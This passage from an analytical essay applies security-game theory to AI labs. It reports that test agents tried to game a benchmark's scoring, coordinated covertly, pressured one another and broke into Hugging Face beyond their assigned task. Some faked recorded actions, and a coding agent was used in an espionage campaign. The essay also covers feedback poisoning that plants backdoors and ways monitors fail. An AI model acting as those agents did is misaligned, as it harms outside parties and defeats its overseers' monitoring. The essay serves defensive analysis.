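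Whether to randomise also depends on how detection grows with effort. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reports a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour that an inspector with two sites should visit one at random if returns to effort at a site increase, and divide the effort between both if they diminish. Suppose a full day's review catches 80% of failures. If half a day catches only 30%, because the reviewer needs the morning to understand the system, it is better to choose between two domains by coin toss, which catches 40% on average. If half a day catches 60%, the reviewer should split every day between the two domains instead of randomising.

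A company also has to know its detection rate before it can make any of these adjustments. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for agents who misreport, but leaves noisy and partial verification as an open problem.

### Colluding contributors and unknown harms

Attackers can avoid the risk of corrupting comparisons repeatedly from one account by dividing the work among many. If 50 accounts corrupt one comparison each, a company that checks 5% of comparisons at random will catch two or three of them. Banning those accounts leaves about 47 corrupted comparisons, unless the company can identify the group's other accounts.

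Comparing contributors' answers may not help. *VISTA* (2026), which studies machine learning on untrusted computers, notes that methods based on redundancy generally lose effectiveness when honest contributors are a minority. An APT would struggle to outnumber all of a company's annotators, but might manage this on a specialist subject that few people annotate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers checking whether an annotator's answers are consistent, but an attacker who lies consistently would pass.

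Checks by a trusted expert don't depend on a majority, but the expert has to recognise a corrupted comparison. Liu and colleagues recommend check questions with clear answers, because honest people disagree about unclear ones. An attacker who knows this can answer every clear question correctly and corrupt only the comparisons where an honest annotator might have chosen either option.

The company must also guess how much harm a corrupted item would cause. A wrong guess sends reviewers to the wrong items, just as the outdated payoff for the gateway misdirected the monitor. Ordinary audits may never correct the guess. Kim and colleagues warn that poisoned feedback can plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Reviewers who don't know the trigger could test the model for months without seeing it misbehave.

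## Attacks involving AI systems in 2025 and 2026

To compute an equilibrium, a company has to specify the players, their moves and their payoffs before anyone attacks. Investigators have described two recent attacks involving AI in enough detail to check whether a defender could have specified these in advance.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese government sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts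 as it found them and notified affected organisations.

The group wanted intelligence, as state-sponsored groups often do, but its division of labour was unusual. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

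Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account, because it names no victims and includes no technical traces that other companies could search for. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and it has a commercial interest in arguing that defenders need the same model. The *November cyber roundup* from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, contrasted the account with a Google research paper, which had concluded that existing AI attack tools were still being tested and not very successful. The disagreement matters less now, because other organisations have since reported many AI-assisted attacks.

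The targets could have specified most of this game beforehand. A government agency already expects spies, and this group relied mainly on publicly available tools. But they would probably have got the cost of an attack wrong. If human labour is the main cost and people do only 10% to 20% of the work, an attack costs between a tenth and a fifth of what it used to. If "a handful" means five, one attempt in six succeeded. A group that can afford 30 attempts can do well at that rate, which a game with a single attempt doesn't represent.

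Anthropic doesn't name the technology companies, so its account doesn't show whether the attackers tried to break into another AI developer. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which doesn't require a break-in. Neither case is a confirmed attempt by a state-linked group to steal weights. The public record may be a poor guide to how often such attempts happen, because thieves hide successful thefts and victims may not notice them.

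### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. The main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026).

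OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% quickly joined, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

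This was not an APT in the usual sense, because no government or criminal group directed it and the agents weren't trying to keep a hidden foothold in Hugging Face for months. The attack matters here because nobody had foreseen either the players or their payoffs.

The agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored, so they searched Hugging Face for clues. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained that way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

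An analyst who knew the real scoring rule would therefore have concluded that the agents had nothing to gain from the attack. Predicting it would have required knowing about their mistaken belief. The motive wasn't obvious afterwards either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to the benchmark. A defender who based a game on that explanation would have guarded the solutions.

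Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A few looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to take such risks. A threat to fail any agent caught cheating would not have deterred the agents that took these risks. A more accurate model would treat the 700 agents as one attacker, even though nobody had put them under common control.

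The number of agents also made a breach more likely. If each of 700 agents independently had a 0.5% chance of finding a way in, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would succeed. Because the agents shared their findings, the others could then use the same way in. In the real attack, hundreds of agents switched to Hugging Face after one found a weakness and another confirmed it.

Games with several types of attacker, such as ARMOR's, would not have solved the problem, because Hugging Face would have had to include another company's test agents among the types. If a defender gives a type a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the evidence.

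Agents had also faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the records METR examined. The fakes METR found were small tests, but it can't rule out having missed larger ones. A monitor that relies on such records may miss an attack even if it is running at the time.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not cover later events, in which agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has therefore had a confirmed break-in, carried out by its own agents.

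Other companies now have reason to add test agents to their list of players. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers had combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre's assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), described the attacks as quicker, cheaper and more persistent than before. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), none of the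 weaknesses was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the tools search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. They also generate a lot of suspicious activity, so defenders can detect them easily, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier. The FBI has found that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools.

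Familiar weaknesses make a security game easier to build in one respect, because the defender can list more of them in advance. In its annual review chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also thinks AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. In the model, the attacker's gains stay the same, but each attempt takes less time and effort.

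However, an attacker can combine several weaknesses, as with jailbreak tricks, so a list of individual weaknesses does not show every possible attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used several models to look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The search cost less than £150, and a routine review would probably have missed the route.

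AISI has also tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run. The median cost per success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

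The network's builders had therefore not listed the routes the models used. But the network had no security team to notice or respond, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The test shows that models can find unlisted routes at low cost, but it did not measure whether they can do so undetected.

### What cheaper attempts do to an equilibrium

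The two-asset example assumes that attacking costs the attacker nothing, so lower attack costs would not change the advice to guard the store two-thirds of the time. Lower costs would matter where the cost of attacking is what deters the attacker.

Suppose the attacker gains whatever the company loses, but must pay 2.1 to attack and can choose not to. If the monitor follows the equilibrium mix, an attack brings in 2 on average, so the attacker stays away and the company loses nothing. If the cost falls by about 10%, to 1.9, attacking becomes profitable and the company's expected loss rises from 0 to 2. The company can't restore deterrence by changing the probabilities, because no mix with one monitor holds the attacker's average gain below 2.

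When each attempt costs less, an attacker can also make more of them. Suppose an attacker has $10,000 and each attempt on a real network has a 5% chance of success. At $429 per attempt, the attacker can afford 23 attempts and has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. At $168, the attacker can afford 59 attempts, and the chance rises to 95%.

To deter an attacker who doesn't have a fixed budget, a company has to make each attempt worth less than it costs. If stolen weights were worth $10 million to the attacker and an attempt cost $50,000, the company would have to keep the chance of success below 1 in 200. If an attempt cost $168, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 60,000. Randomising a monitor's position can't bring the chance anywhere near that low, because the two-asset mix leaves the store unguarded one time in three.

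In FlipIt, only the ratio of the two sides' costs matters. In the earlier example, a move cost the defender 1 and the attacker 2, and the defender netted 1/2. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 0.2, the attacker nets 0.8 in equilibrium and the defender nets nothing. To drive the attacker out, the defender would have to move every 0.4 units of time, which would cost 2.5 per unit of time to protect a resource worth 1.

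If AI also cut the defender's cost to a tenth, both sides would move ten times as often and the defender would again net 1/2. But according to Martin, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Resets also don't recover weights that someone has already copied.

These examples include only the cost of making an attempt, but getting caught also costs the attacker. Suppose nearly all attempts fail, the defender catches half of the failures, and each catch costs the attacker $20,000 in lost access and tools. An attempt then costs about $10,000 on average, and the cost of running the model hardly matters. Defenders can raise attackers' costs this way because current tools are so easy to detect. However, threat analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new software for each target. Catching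 them once may therefore reveal less about their other operations, and so cost them less.

### What official guidance recommends

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As KBY Technologies describes it, the advice has three priorities:

- Remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it, and fix flaws in the rest within hours.
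- Replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor.
- Strengthen the rest of the network with better logins, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks.

The NCSC has also published interim guidance on AI agents. According to Darktrace's *AI agents securing the path from intent to action*, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and few permissions, limiting the systems and data it can reach, monitoring it, and ensuring that people can intervene.

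To protect model weights, RAND recommends access control, isolation, monitoring and fewer copies. Its study groups 38 types of attack into nine categories (Hogan Lovells, *Picking AI's Brain*) and estimates how feasible each type is for different kinds of attacker (Irregular). Those estimates are close to what a modeller would need for a security game, although each type of attack covers many specific routes.

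RAND defines its five security levels by the attacker that a company needs to stop. Level 3 is for criminal groups and insiders, level 4 for the standard operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 for those agencies' top-priority operations. A company chooses a level and then tries to make that attacker unlikely to succeed by any route. In a security game, by contrast, the defender has fixed resources and decides how much of the time to leave each route open.

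None of the measures described here depends on a random draw. A company can publish the rule that only certain machines may connect to the weights store, and an intruder who learns the rule still can't connect from another machine.

However, RAND's levels may become less distinct as attacks get cheaper. Anthropic found that AI agents can now do the work of teams of experienced hackers, so a criminal group may soon have abilities that only a state agency had when RAND defined the levels. The NCSC expects open models to match the cyber capability of the Zero Energy models during 2027. In May 2025 it also predicted that developers would almost certainly put speed ahead of adequate security, so they may be slow to harden their systems.

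### Removing a route instead of mixing over it

Removing a route means making an attack by that route impossible, for example by disconnecting a server. In the two-asset example, suppose the company isolates the weights store so that no intruder can reach it. The monitor can then always stay at the gateway, and the expected loss falls from 2 to zero.

The benefit of closing the route is even larger against an attacker who keeps trying, because a random schedule eventually leaves the store unguarded during an attempt. The company also doesn't have to keep a random draw secret, estimate the attacker's payoffs or predict how the attacker will reason.

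A security game can still help the company decide which route to remove. Take the version with a build server, where an unguarded attack costs 10 at the server, 6 at the store and 3 at the gateway. With one monitor, the expected losses are:

| Routes removed | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75 |
| Gateway | 3.75 |
| Store | 2.31 |
| Build server | 2.00 |
| Build server and store | 0 |

Removing the gateway achieves nothing because the monitor never guarded it and the attacker already had better options. Removing the build server saves the most, even though the monitor already guarded it 62.5% of the time.

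The table also shows that the benefit of removing routes depends on how many remain. With one monitor and ten routes, each worth 6, the expected loss is 5.4. Removing five routes only reduces it to 4.8, removing three more reduces it to 3, and removing a ninth reduces it to zero. A company that closes only half of its routes may therefore gain little against an attacker who can find the others.

Broad restrictions can also block attack routes that nobody has listed. If only two named machines could connect to the weights store, an intruder on the build server could not copy the weights, even if the company had overlooked that server when it wrote the rule. The intruder could still use the server to tamper with the next model, so the company would need another restriction to prevent that.

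Keeping fewer copies of the weights similarly removes routes. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least one is 39% with 50 copies and 5% with five. The gain is smaller if the copies share a flaw, because an attacker who can steal one can steal any.

A company can't remove every route an attacker could use, because a deployed model has to run on servers that receive users' requests, and agents have to reach their tools. The company has to guard the routes that remain, and a mixed strategy can help if it has too few monitors to cover them all.

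A company also has to check that closed routes really are closed. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they communicated through a shared service for installing software. In Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models internal access that AISI had not intended. If a model can search a system for under £150, as AISI's did, the company can probably afford to test every supposedly closed route rather than a random selection.
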